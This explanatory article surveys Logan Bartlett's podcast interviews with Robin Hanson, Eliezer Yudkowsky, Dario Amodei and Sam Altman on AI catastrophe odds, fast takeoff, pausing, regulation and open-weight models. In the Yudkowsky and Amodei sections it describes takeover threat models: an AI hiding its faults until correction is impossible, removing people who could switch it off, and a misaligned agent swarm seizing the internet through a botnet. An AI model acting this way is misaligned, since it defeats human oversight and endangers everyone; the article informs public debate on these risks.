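# What Logan Bartlett asks AI founders and researchers about safety, risk and competition

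## The show and the questions that come back

Logan Bartlett is a venture capitalist who hosts *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a long-form interview podcast about technology and business. Most of his guests are founders and chief executives who explain how they built their companies. Since early 2023, a few have also talked about the dangers of artificial intelligence. They include the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, an economist who doubts the danger, and a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Several questions come up in more than one of these interviews, including whether AI will end humanity and whether its development should pause.

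Bartlett approaches the subject as a software investor. He joined Redpoint in 2020 after six years at Battery Ventures, another venture firm, according to Redpoint's *Logan Bartlett*, his biography on the firm's website. He is now a managing director and mostly backs business software companies at Series B and Series C, usually a company's second and third big rounds of funding. According to StepStone Group's *Logan Bartlett*, a speaker's biography, he earlier spent four years in investment banking, and at Redpoint he led the investments in Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending, and Cyera, a data security company. The heads of both companies have been guests on his podcast.

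### From Cartoon Avatars to AI

The podcast began in early 2022 under the name *Cartoon Avatars*. Its second episode, *Wordle, Wordcels & Shape Rotators, Miami Tech, and FB Earnings*, came out on 5 February 2022. Bartlett co-hosted with Zak Kukoff and Nikita Bier, and the three spent 41 minutes on the week's technology gossip. An early description of the podcast advertised memes, Twitter feuds and the things technology people discuss only in private group chats.

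By that summer Bartlett was inviting guests to debate. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show* lists several 2022 episodes with debates about cryptocurrency, in which the entrepreneur Zach Weinberg was the regular sceptic. When the entrepreneur Liron Shapira recommended the journalist David Lidsky's profile of Bartlett in January 2023, he recalled telling Lidsky that the show was the debate forum the technology industry had been lacking. The show's new name dates from the same month. Trusted Insight's *Logan Bartlett’s reluctant journey to tech podcast stardom* (2023), a repost of the profile's opening, describes Bartlett as ready to embrace podcasting "at least for one more year".

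He went on for much longer than that, and company-building became the show's main subject. The thirty episodes of The Logan Bartlett Show released between February and October 2024 feature guests such as the heads of a home-goods retailer, an energy drink company and a brewer of non-alcoholic beer. Only a handful are about AI itself rather than a company that uses it.

The Logan Bartlett Show turned to AI in early 2023, starting with the business side. On 6 January Bartlett interviewed Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 17 February two of Bartlett's Redpoint colleagues, Jason Warner and Jacob Effron, explained how AI models work. Danger became a main subject in April, in an episode with the economist Robin Hanson. A week later, two senior Redpoint partners came on to explain why AI would be bigger than mobile phones.

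These are the episodes that bear on risk, some only in passing:

| Date | Guest | Role at the time | Bearing on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2023 | Emad Mostaque | Founder and CEO, Stability AI | Possible regulation, effects on society |
| 7 April 2023 | Robin Hanson | Economist, George Mason University | Main subject |
| 6 May 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Main subject |
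| 19 May 2023 | Aaron Levie | Co-founder and CEO, Box | "AI doom", among business topics |
| 6 October 2023 | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and CEO, Anthropic | A large part |
| 29 March 2024 | Aravind Srinivas | CEO, Perplexity | Predictions of a utopian AI future |
| 14 May 2024 | Sam Altman | CEO, OpenAI | Several short chapters |
| 23 August 2024 | Josh Wolfe | Co-founder, Lux Capital | Ethics of AI and defence technology |
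| Later, undated | Joe Hudson | Executive coach to OpenAI's research and compute teams | Scepticism and trust in AI |

Later guests from the industry mostly talked about business. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board, but the chapters of his interview on Redpoint Ventures' *The Logan Bartlett Show* cover pricing, competition, software agents and careers, and none covers safety. Redpoint also has a separate AI podcast, Unsupervised Learning, hosted by Effron, which may have taken some guests who would otherwise have talked to Bartlett about the technology. It re-released the Altman interview within a week as *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) Talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* (2024).

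Four interviews on The Logan Bartlett Show contain most of the material on risk. The earliest, *Robin Hanson (Economist) -So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?*, runs an hour and a half. *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity* followed a month later and runs three hours and 18 minutes. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated AI with each other about 15 years earlier. *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023) runs an hour and 49 minutes. *Sam Altman (CEO, OpenAI) talks GPT-4o and Predicts the Future of AI* (2024) is by far the shortest at 47 minutes. Altman recorded it on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text.

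Bartlett explained his purpose only for the Yudkowsky interview. In the episode notes he wrote that Yudkowsky "genuinely believes all of the stuff he says", and that he wanted to hear how Yudkowsky came to believe it and to understand AI better. He also hoped to "bridge the divide" between people who think "we're headed off a cliff" and people who think AI is "not a big deal". The notes link to background material, including a talk by Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard and his "death with dignity" essay.

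### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Guests define it differently, and some reject the term. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. If alignment fails, a system may do harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. *Misuse*, a separate worry, means people using AI to do harm on purpose, which a perfectly obedient system would make easier.

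*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The number means little unless the person also specifies the outcome and the period. A 10 percent chance of human extinction this century is quite different from a 10 percent chance of a very bad decade.

*Scaling* means improving AI models by training them with more computing power, more data and more parameters, the numbers inside a model that are set during training. A *fast takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months, too fast for society to respond. Much of the argument about risk depends on whether a fast takeoff will happen. If AI improves gradually, people can find and fix faults in one system before the next, stronger one arrives, but in a fast takeoff they may get only one attempt.

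The rest are about what companies and governments should do. A *pause* is a deliberate, shared halt to training more capable models, as an open letter proposed in March 2023, shortly before the Hanson interview. Under Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy*, the company commits to stronger safety measures as its models reach more dangerous abilities, and training can continue as long as those measures keep up. An *open-source* model, or more exactly an open-weight one, is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its maker cannot recall it after release. *Race dynamics* are the pressures that push competing labs or countries to move faster and take less care than each would choose alone.

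### Nine questions, four guests

The table below matches nine questions to the chapter titles of the four interviews. The minutes are the rounded time from the start of one chapter to the start of the next.

| Question | Hanson, April 2023 | Yudkowsky, May 2023 | Amodei, October 2023 | Altman, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How is AI or AGI defined? | *Defining basic concepts* (4 min) | *How would you define artificial intelligence?* (9 min) | *Why don't you like the term AGI?* (5 min) | *Debunking AGI* (4 min) |
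| Will AI end humanity? | *A.I. Doomerism* (4 min) | *Why is it inevitable?* (8 min) and others | *Will AI destroy humanity?* (35 seconds) | None |
| How probable is catastrophe? | None | None | *Probability of AI Catastrophe* (3 min) | None |
| What will happen by a given date? | *Predictions by 2028* (6 min) | None | *2024 AI Predictions* (12 min) | None |
| Will there be a fast takeoff? | *Fast takeoff scenario* (7 min) | *Fast takeoff* (8 min) | None | *Fast Takeoff Scenarios* (2 min) |
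| Should development pause? | *Pausing development on A.I.* (5 min) | None | *Should we pause AI progress?* (2 min) | None |
| What about regulation? | None | None | *Testifying in front of Congress* (3 min) | *Navigating AI Ethics and Regulation* (2 min) |
| What about open-source models? | None | None | *Dario's opinion on open-source models* (4 min) | Part of a chapter on OpenAI's business (6 min) |
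| Are labs racing each other? | None | None | None | None |

A chapter title is good evidence that a subject came up and roughly when, but it doesn't show what the guest answered, and often doesn't show who raised the subject. Only a recording, a transcript or a reliable report can establish an answer. A gap in the table is weaker evidence that a subject didn't come up, because a chapter can cover subjects its title doesn't mention. Yudkowsky's interview, for example, has 22 chapters that average nine minutes each, which leaves room for a lot of conversation that the titles don't reflect.

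With that allowance, the question of definition is the only one that appears in all four columns. Bartlett reached it within the first seven minutes with Hanson and Yudkowsky, as a way to introduce the subject. With Amodei and Altman it came much later and was about the term "AGI" itself, which both chapter titles treat as problematic. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is hard to check if the speaker doesn't accept the term.

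Three of the interviews have a chapter on fast takeoff, but Amodei's does not. Two have a chapter on a pause, both from within seven months of the open letter. Yudkowsky's interview has no pause chapter. The closest one in The Logan Bartlett Show's list is eight minutes on nearly the opposite proposal, whether the industry could develop AI first and fix the problems afterwards. Altman's interview, from more than a year after the letter, has no pause chapter either. Interest in a pause may have faded by then, or a 47-minute interview on a launch day may have left no room for it.

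The interviews spend very different amounts of time on whether AI will end humanity. Besides the chapter in the table, Yudkowsky's interview has 22 minutes under the heading "The deadly stuff" and another nine on why a superintelligent system would want to end humanity. Amodei's chapter on whether AI will end humanity lasts 35 seconds, but his interview returns to the subject almost forty minutes later with the only chapter in the four lists on the probability of catastrophe, followed by four minutes on misuse. He also has a seven-minute chapter on his biggest safety concerns and another of the same length on the responsible scaling policy. Altman's chapters on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), regulation, safety and takeoff add up to about six and a half minutes.

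Regulation and open-source models come up only with the two chief executives. This is unsurprising, since Amodei had testified before Congress and both men run companies that must decide whether to release their models' parameters.

Dated predictions are the easiest answers to check later, and two guests' episodes, Hanson's and Amodei's, each have a chapter of them. The title of Hanson's chapter is garbled, but it seems to be about which lines AI will still not have crossed by 2028. Amodei's chapter covers 2024, and the notes to his episode of The Logan Bartlett Show mention predictions for 2025 and beyond.

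The last row is empty because no chapter title in the four interviews is about race dynamics, meaning how competition affects everyone's caution. The closest are Yudkowsky's chapters on Elon Musk and OpenAI and on an interview with Altman, where the subject could easily have come up. The gap is odd because competition comes up on the podcast all the time, though as a question about markets, which an investor has every reason to ask. Levie discussed whether start-ups or established companies would win in AI, and a March 2024 episode with Weinberg has "Who Will Win In AI" in its title. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, gave his view of hype and reality in "the AI race".

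Bartlett also returns to two questions that are not in the table. One is about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, successive OpenAI language models. His interviews with Yudkowsky and Amodei each have a chapter comparing the two, and Hanson's has one on GPT-4 alone. The other is how things might go well. Yudkowsky's interview has 14 minutes, late in the third hour, on the most optimistic path to survival, and Amodei's closes with his optimistic outlook on AI.

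## Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky: will AI destroy humanity?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued publicly about AI since 2008, when both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed over whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Bartlett interviewed them a month apart in spring 2023. The notes to the Hanson episode of The Logan Bartlett Show link to a recording of one of their earlier debates.

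The old argument had started again that winter, when Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that humanity was about to build an AI that would destroy it and could do little to prevent this. The writer Richard Hanania said in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that the appearance had taken him aback, and he interviewed Hanson to hear the other side.

The show notes leave out the answers, but both men have given their views on the same subjects in other interviews and in their own writing. Either may have expressed them differently to Bartlett.

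### Hanson: too early to worry

Hanson's longest chapter, at ten minutes, is on alignment. In CSPI's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, the podcast version of the Hanania interview, he said that worrying about controlling a superintelligence before anyone knows what one will look like is a waste of time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in 2019, he had similarly said that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, because it will be a big part of the world when it arrives, but that this was probably the wrong time.

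Hanson reasons that engineers learn to make machines safe by watching particular machines fail, so work done before the machine exists may solve the wrong problem. This works only if there is enough time left to do the work once the design is clear, so his view of alignment depends on his view of takeoff.

Hanson also sees alignment as a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem. An owner (the principal) relies on somebody (the agent) who has different aims and knows more about the work, as shareholders rely on managers. Hanson told Hanania that this was not a major worry with AI, and he has argued elsewhere that economists' models don't show the problem getting worse as agents get smarter. But those models usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract, and a superintelligent system might be able to ignore the courts.

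That makes the next chapter, on property rights, important even though it lasts only two minutes. Hanson has long compared people in a world of more capable AIs to retirees, who live on their savings in a country run by younger, more capable people. Retirees don't need the young to share their values, only to obey the law. If AIs use contracts and ownership to deal with one another, they have a reason to preserve the system that also protects human savings.

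Others have since discussed similar ideas. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, the law professor Peter Salib argued that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, hold property and sue people. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses a harder case, the British settlement of Tasmania. The settlers had well-developed property law among themselves, but the Aboriginal Tasmanians still lost nearly all their land. A legal system protects only those the powerful agree to include, and the retiree comparison assumes that AIs would include us.

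The chapter called "A.I. Critic Scenario" runs eight minutes. In blog posts around that time, Hanson broke the standard story of disaster into assumptions, roughly as follows:

1. An AI system finds a way to improve itself that is far better than anything its rivals have.
2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks.
3. It keeps working through many rounds of improvement.
4. The system's owners don't notice, or don't stop it.
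5. The system starts to act on plans of its own.
6. Its aims move so far from the original ones that it is willing to kill everyone.

Hanson finds each assumption doubtful, and Yudkowsky's scenario requires all of them to be true. If six independent assumptions each had a 40 percent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be only about 0.4 percent. Hanson told Hanania that the chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario was less than 1 percent.

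Liron Shapira recommended The Logan Bartlett Show's *So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?* (2023) on the day it came out. He compared his own 45 percent estimate of the chance of doom with Hanson's estimate of less than 1 percent, but still called Hanson one of the smartest and best-informed thinkers on the subject.

These steps are connected, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. A system that improves itself very quickly is also more likely to get past its owners, so the fourth step becomes much more probable once the first three have happened. Multiplying small probabilities also quickly produces a tiny one. *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, includes a calculation that multiplies 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 1 percent to get one in ten million. Almost all of that confidence comes from treating the steps as independent. Hanson's estimate is far less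 extreme but has the same weakness.

The chapter title describes a pause in development "to focus on implications". Hanson's view of timing implies that a pause would achieve little, since researchers would spend it studying systems that don't exist yet. On another podcast that year, he was more worried about AI regulation than about AI itself. Many people who feared AI much more than Hanson also opposed stopping. *AI #11* (2023), a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Hinton thought a halt was impossible and wanted equal effort put into preventing the bad consequences.

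The notes to The Logan Bartlett Show's *So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?* don't list Hanson's predictions for 2028, so we can't compare them with AI at the end of 2026. The deadline is also still more than a year away. *2023 in AI predictions* includes a broader forecast from Hanson, that AI will take "Centuries" to surpass people at almost all tasks. AI's progress since then makes that look much too long, though the question will remain open until AI does surpass them.

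### Yudkowsky: disaster as the default

Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky's interview went well because Bartlett asked his questions and then let him talk. He compared it with two other long Yudkowsky interviews. The Bankless hosts were hearing the whole idea for the first time, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued back and went deeper in places. Mowshowitz recommended starting with Bartlett's interview, then Patel's. Shapira called Bartlett's interview his top recommendation of the last few years.

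Yudkowsky's episode first appeared as The Logan Bartlett Show's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Says It's Too Late to Save Humanity* (2023). The current title, in which he "Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity", is less categorical, but the notes still include the original description of his view, that AI will "inevitably lead to our demise". Hanson's title is also cautious, since it ends with a question mark.

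The early chapters cover Yudkowsky's change of mind. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build advanced AI. He assumed at first that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. The chapter after the one on the institute is called "Maybe AI doesn't end up automatically doing the right thing". The rest of his argument starts from the point that how good a system is at achieving aims doesn't determine which aims it has.

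A later chapter covers the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce. Developers choose the score, and training adjusts the system's parameters until it does well, but nobody writes the system's aims directly. Yudkowsky has long compared this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. He makes the same case in his later book with Nate Soares. According to Lawfare's account of it, a successful chess engine protects its queen because this reliably helps it win, and in general training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things. Those wants may be only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded, just as people crave ice cream and Doritos although evolution favoured survival and reproduction.

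This is why Yudkowsky thinks disaster is the default outcome. A capable system could end up with any of very many aims, and only a few of them would let people survive. Developers would have to produce one of those few through training, which doesn't let them set a system's aims directly. The argument is weaker if training gets close enough to the intended aims in practice, or if a system with slightly wrong aims does only slight harm. Yudkowsky rejects the second possibility for a superintelligence because it would pursue its aims much further than any person could.

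Bartlett also raised the reply that the industry could build AI first and fix the problems afterwards, as has happened with most technology. Aeroplanes, for example, became safer because investigators found out why earlier ones had crashed. Yudkowsky objects that this method only works if people survive the failures. A system too weak to take over can fail safely, but it may not have the faults that matter in a stronger one. If a system is strong enough to take over, it may hide its faults until correction is impossible, and nobody would then survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

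Hanson's approach is close to the one Yudkowsky rejects. After Shapira and Hanson debated for two hours on Shapira's podcast, a reader of *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* complained that Hanson's position amounted to releasing AI and dealing with it afterward. Another comment there argues that nuclear weapons aren't an example of people coping with a dangerous technology, since the world has avoided disaster partly by luck.

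Another problem is knowing when to act. An early chapter is about the purpose of a "firm alarm", evidently a slip for "fire alarm". Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that a fire alarm's main use is social. People who see smoke often stay in their seats if nobody else moves, and the alarm lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He expected no such signal for AGI.

In *AI #11*, for example, a reader who had worked in robotics suggested some alarms, including self-driving cars that can get through a construction zone on a rainy night and robots that can run new wiring through old walls. Mowshowitz objected that this meant waiting until AI had solved robotics to worry that it might. The reader replied that he had meant the kind of alarm that tells a fire service how many engines to send to a fire already burning.

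Midway through, the interview turns to how a machine could kill people, with a chapter on protein folding followed by "The deadly stuff". Yudkowsky's usual example is a system that understands proteins well enough to design tiny biological machines and gets ordinary laboratories to make the parts, so it can act in the physical world without robots. He uses it to argue that software can be dangerous without a body. This is the most speculative part of his case, since nobody has built such machines. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence would probably find a better method than he can think of, which is reasonable but makes the claim hard to test.

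Yudkowsky argues that an AI could destroy humanity without hating it, just as people who build a dam have nothing against the ants in the valley. A system with almost any goal can use more energy and material, and humans live on a planet full of both. People might also switch it off or build a rival, which gives it a practical reason to remove them early. Hanson's retiree would reply that trade takes fewer resources than war, but that holds only while the other side has something to offer or can fight back.

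Near the end, Bartlett asked for the most optimistic path to survival. In his 2022 "death with dignity" essay, Yudkowsky treats survival as so unlikely that the sensible aim is to improve the odds a little. Elsewhere he has described one long shot, in which governments would stop the most advanced AI work everywhere and scientists would use the time to make some people much more intelligent, who would then have a better chance of solving alignment. That would take far longer than the six-month pause proposed in the open letter, which Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

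Bartlett, a venture capitalist, used the last chapter, about four minutes long, to ask, "What role do VCs play in this?" The question was awkward because Yudkowsky thinks the AI industry's success would kill everyone. The show notes don't include his answer. His published demands at the time were aimed at governments. In an essay for *Time* that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions. An investor who turned down an AI company would not bring that about, because the company could usually find another investor.

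### Fast takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about fast takeoff many times before Bartlett asked them about it, and their positions outside the two interviews compare like this:

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a mind capable | Many separate skills and a great deal of accumulated knowledge | A small number of general methods that work in many fields |
| Who pulls ahead | Much of the economy at once, as firms copy and trade | Possibly one system, alone |
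| What people see beforehand | Faster growth and many partial failures | Perhaps nothing out of the ordinary |
| Chances to correct mistakes | Many | One |

Hanson thinks the world economy could double within weeks or months in a future era of growth. His work on economic history treats the past as a series of such eras. The economy doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years or so under industry. In his view, the faster growth would be spread across many firms and machines, and no single project would leave the others behind.

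Yudkowsky may expect less economic growth before an AI catastrophe than Hanson does. In a written debate with another researcher, he said he mainly expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died. Under a test proposed in the same debate, a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would give everyone plenty of warning. In Yudkowsky's scenario there is no such warning, because the decisive AI system doesn't need to sell anything or work through the economy before it acts.

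Hanson and Yudkowsky's central disagreement is over whether general intelligence is a single thing that can improve itself. Hanson once mocked the idea by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness", which gave his Hanania interview its title. He argued that nobody expects a machine that is good at being better to become limitlessly better, because being better at chemistry and being better at law are different achievements. If intelligence is like that, a system that improves one part of itself soon gets stuck on the others and has to buy or copy what it lacks. Yudkowsky points to humans as evidence that a modest change in general ability can have enormous effects. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same design, yet we went to the Moon.

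The language models of 2023 supported part of each man's view. One general training method worked for law, chemistry, poetry and programming, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's collection of separate tools. But the models needed huge amounts of human writing and money, improved over several years, and came from several companies that stayed fairly close in capability, much as Hanson would expect. Hanson thinks this pattern will continue once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, while Yudkowsky thinks it will break at that point, and the 2023 models don't settle who is right.

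### What they have said since

Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In September 2025, he and Soares, who heads MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes an international ban on building superintelligence. Sam Harris interviewed them the same month in *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), asking about survival instincts and deception in AI systems and why prominent people in technology remain sceptical. According to Foyle's summary of another podcast interview, in *Foyle's Shortform*, Yudkowsky said in October 2025 that he would love to be wrong and had arranged his life so that he could admit it without losing his livelihood, but that he saw no reason to do so yet.

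In the later interview *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, from Info-Tech, the host introduces Hanson as someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace humans, at work and almost certainly as a species. Hanson regards advanced AIs as humanity's descendants. He argues that every generation gives way to successors with somewhat different values, and that parents don't usually call this extinction. His interview with Bartlett had a chapter on brain emulation, a related possibility in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular person's brain. Such a copy would have an obvious claim to be that person's heir, but it is less clear why a system trained by a company would be anyone's heir, although it learns from what people have written.

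This changes the meaning of Hanson's "less than 1 percent". The figure is for a sudden takeover that kills everyone, and he can hold to it while expecting machines to replace humanity more slowly. Anyone who also counts the slower replacement as a catastrophe would have to consider Hanson one of Bartlett's more pessimistic guests.

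## Dario Amodei: the odds of catastrophe and the case for building anyway

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that builds AI, and he thinks AI might cause a catastrophe. He was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Bartlett released their interview on The Logan Bartlett Show on 6 October 2023, eleven days after Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. According to the episode's chapter list, they spent 15 seconds on Amazon's investment and a minute and a half on an earlier investment from FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange.

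Journalists repeated one of Amodei's answers from the interview, his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. On the other subjects, this section relies on his essays, his testimony to Congress and other interviews, so he may have said something different to Bartlett.

### Between 10 and 25 percent

Amodei told Bartlett that the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" was between 10 and 25 percent. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* quoted the line within two weeks, and TheBlaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* repeated it from the Daily Mail. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) words it slightly differently but gives the same range.

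In a longer quotation from IBTimes UK, Amodei's figure covers failures of the model itself, misuse by people, organisations or states, and AI "inducing conflict among them". A war between two countries over AI could therefore count, even if every system involved did what its users wanted and most people survived. TheBlaze and NewsBusters ran narrower, more frightening headlines that presented the top of the range as a one-in-four chance of destroying humanity. Amodei's range must include extinction, but the quotations don't show how much of it is extinction or what period it covers.

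He put the chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine" at the remaining 75 to 90 percent. If people avoided the downsides, he thought AI might cure cancer, extend lives and solve problems like mental illness. The two ranges add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a middling result, such as mass unemployment without a collapse, or for a decision not to build the technology. But it was a spoken estimate, and probably too rough to analyze this closely.

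Other people's estimates often cover different outcomes from Amodei's. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists his range beside Elon Musk's figure of around 20 percent and Geoffrey Hinton's of 10 to 20 percent, and notes that some people mean extinction while others include a collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. This may well be a more pessimistic estimate than Amodei's 25 percent, even though it sounds lower, because Amodei's figure includes disasters that people would survive and has no deadline. Hanson's figure of less than 1 percent covers only a sudden takeover, so he and Amodei differ partly because they were counting different things.

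Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI goes badly has changed little. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, asked him for his P(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025) and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well" (TechRadar, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*). The second estimate is higher than the first, but the wording had changed too, so this is weak evidence that he had become more worried.

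### Scaling, safety and a pause

A six-minute chapter early in the interview covers whether scaling and AI safety are intertwined. Shortly before the interview, Fortune (2023) had published Amodei's account of why he left OpenAI. He and his colleagues believed that models would keep improving almost without end with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not make them safe.

At OpenAI the two kinds of work had already become hard to separate. One of Amodei's teams developed a way to train AI on people's preferences and first used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. He then wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, which was one reason to build bigger models. The same training later made language models much more useful as products, so research that began as safety work also helped create the market.

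His view of a pause follows from this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Hanson also thought it was too early for useful alignment work, but Amodei responded by building the stronger models himself.

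The argument covers only one use of a pause. Governments could also have used the time to write laws, which doesn't require a model capable of deception. Amodei's essay later lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

Anthropic's alternative was its responsible scaling policy, published less than three weeks before the interview. The policy sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The models Anthropic was selling in 2023 were at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if, for example, it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. Anthropic must then protect it better against theft and users who try to trick it into giving dangerous information. Until those protections are ready, the company has to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it off the market.

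Anthropic's staff once feared that a new model had reached level 3. They tested it for almost a week, decided that it hadn't, and released it a little late. Amodei called even this delay "painful" because of the competition. The episode is some evidence that the policy affects decisions, but Anthropic wrote the rules, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

### Misuse and the testimony to Congress

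Amodei warned mainly about biological weapons when he testified to a Senate committee in July 2023. He said that current models made too many mistakes to guide an attack but that serious risks might arrive within two to three years. His Dwarkesh Podcast interview the next month, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, had separate chapters on bioterrorism and cybersecurity. He treated extinction as a more distant problem, telling Fortune in July that people shouldn't "freak out about" existential risks, which he said lay at the end of AI's exponential progress.

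The testimony's forecast has a deadline of mid-2026, and Anthropic's own decisions fit it fairly well. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. This precaution doesn't prove that the model had the ability.

Amodei's idea of misuse also includes misuse by people who already have power. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said he worried more about economics and the concentration of power than about whether life would still have meaning, and that he worried most about the abuse of power. A safeguard that stops a lone terrorist from getting instructions would not stop a government that owns the model from misusing it.

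### AGI and other predictions

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, which he wrote in a 2024 essay had picked up too much hype and baggage from science fiction. He described powerful AI as a system that could outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The description is easier to test than "human-level", though people could still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

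Press reports left out what Amodei told Bartlett to expect in 2024 and 2025, but several of his later forecasts have dates. In January 2026 he wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. By September, according to Amodei, AI's growing ability to help build its successors was already speeding up progress drastically. That puts the forecast on track, although people still direct the work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he expected powerful AI within a year or two, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

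Amodei also warns in his September essay that within 6 to 12 months (March 2027 at the earliest), a badly aligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

### Open-source models

Amodei's best-known remark on open-source models is from July 2025, when he called open source a "red herring" on the Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). Discussing competition, he said that when a rival releases a model, he cares whether it is good, and that whether it is open makes little difference. Somebody still has to pay to run a large model, and downloading its parameters doesn't let people read and understand it as they can ordinary source code.

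This answers an investor's question better than a safety question. Openness may have little effect on Anthropic's sales, but it matters a great deal for safety because a developer can't take back a dangerous model once it is out. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip company Nvidia accused Anthropic of lobbying against open source and said this was no "race to the top". Anthropic replied that Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

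The dispute returned in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an appeal urging Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

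In his statement, published by Anthropic, he proposed testing the most capable models, open or closed, and exempting weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would determine whether openness made a model more dangerous. He admitted that this would work only if it was global and included China. A single country could defeat it by releasing untested models that anyone could download.

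### Why build it?

Amodei's fullest answer is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train and test their models and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A careful leading company can therefore reduce the risk from everyone's models through what he calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety methods and have to match its standards to attract staff.

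His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Amodei also thinks refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

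The obvious objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that at OpenAI, Amodei wanted to scale language models as fast as possible but delay their release to give the company time to make them safe. Instead, GPT-3 helped prompt researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to build larger models of their own. Amodei partly accepts the objection, writing that a leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that its record supports the strategy.

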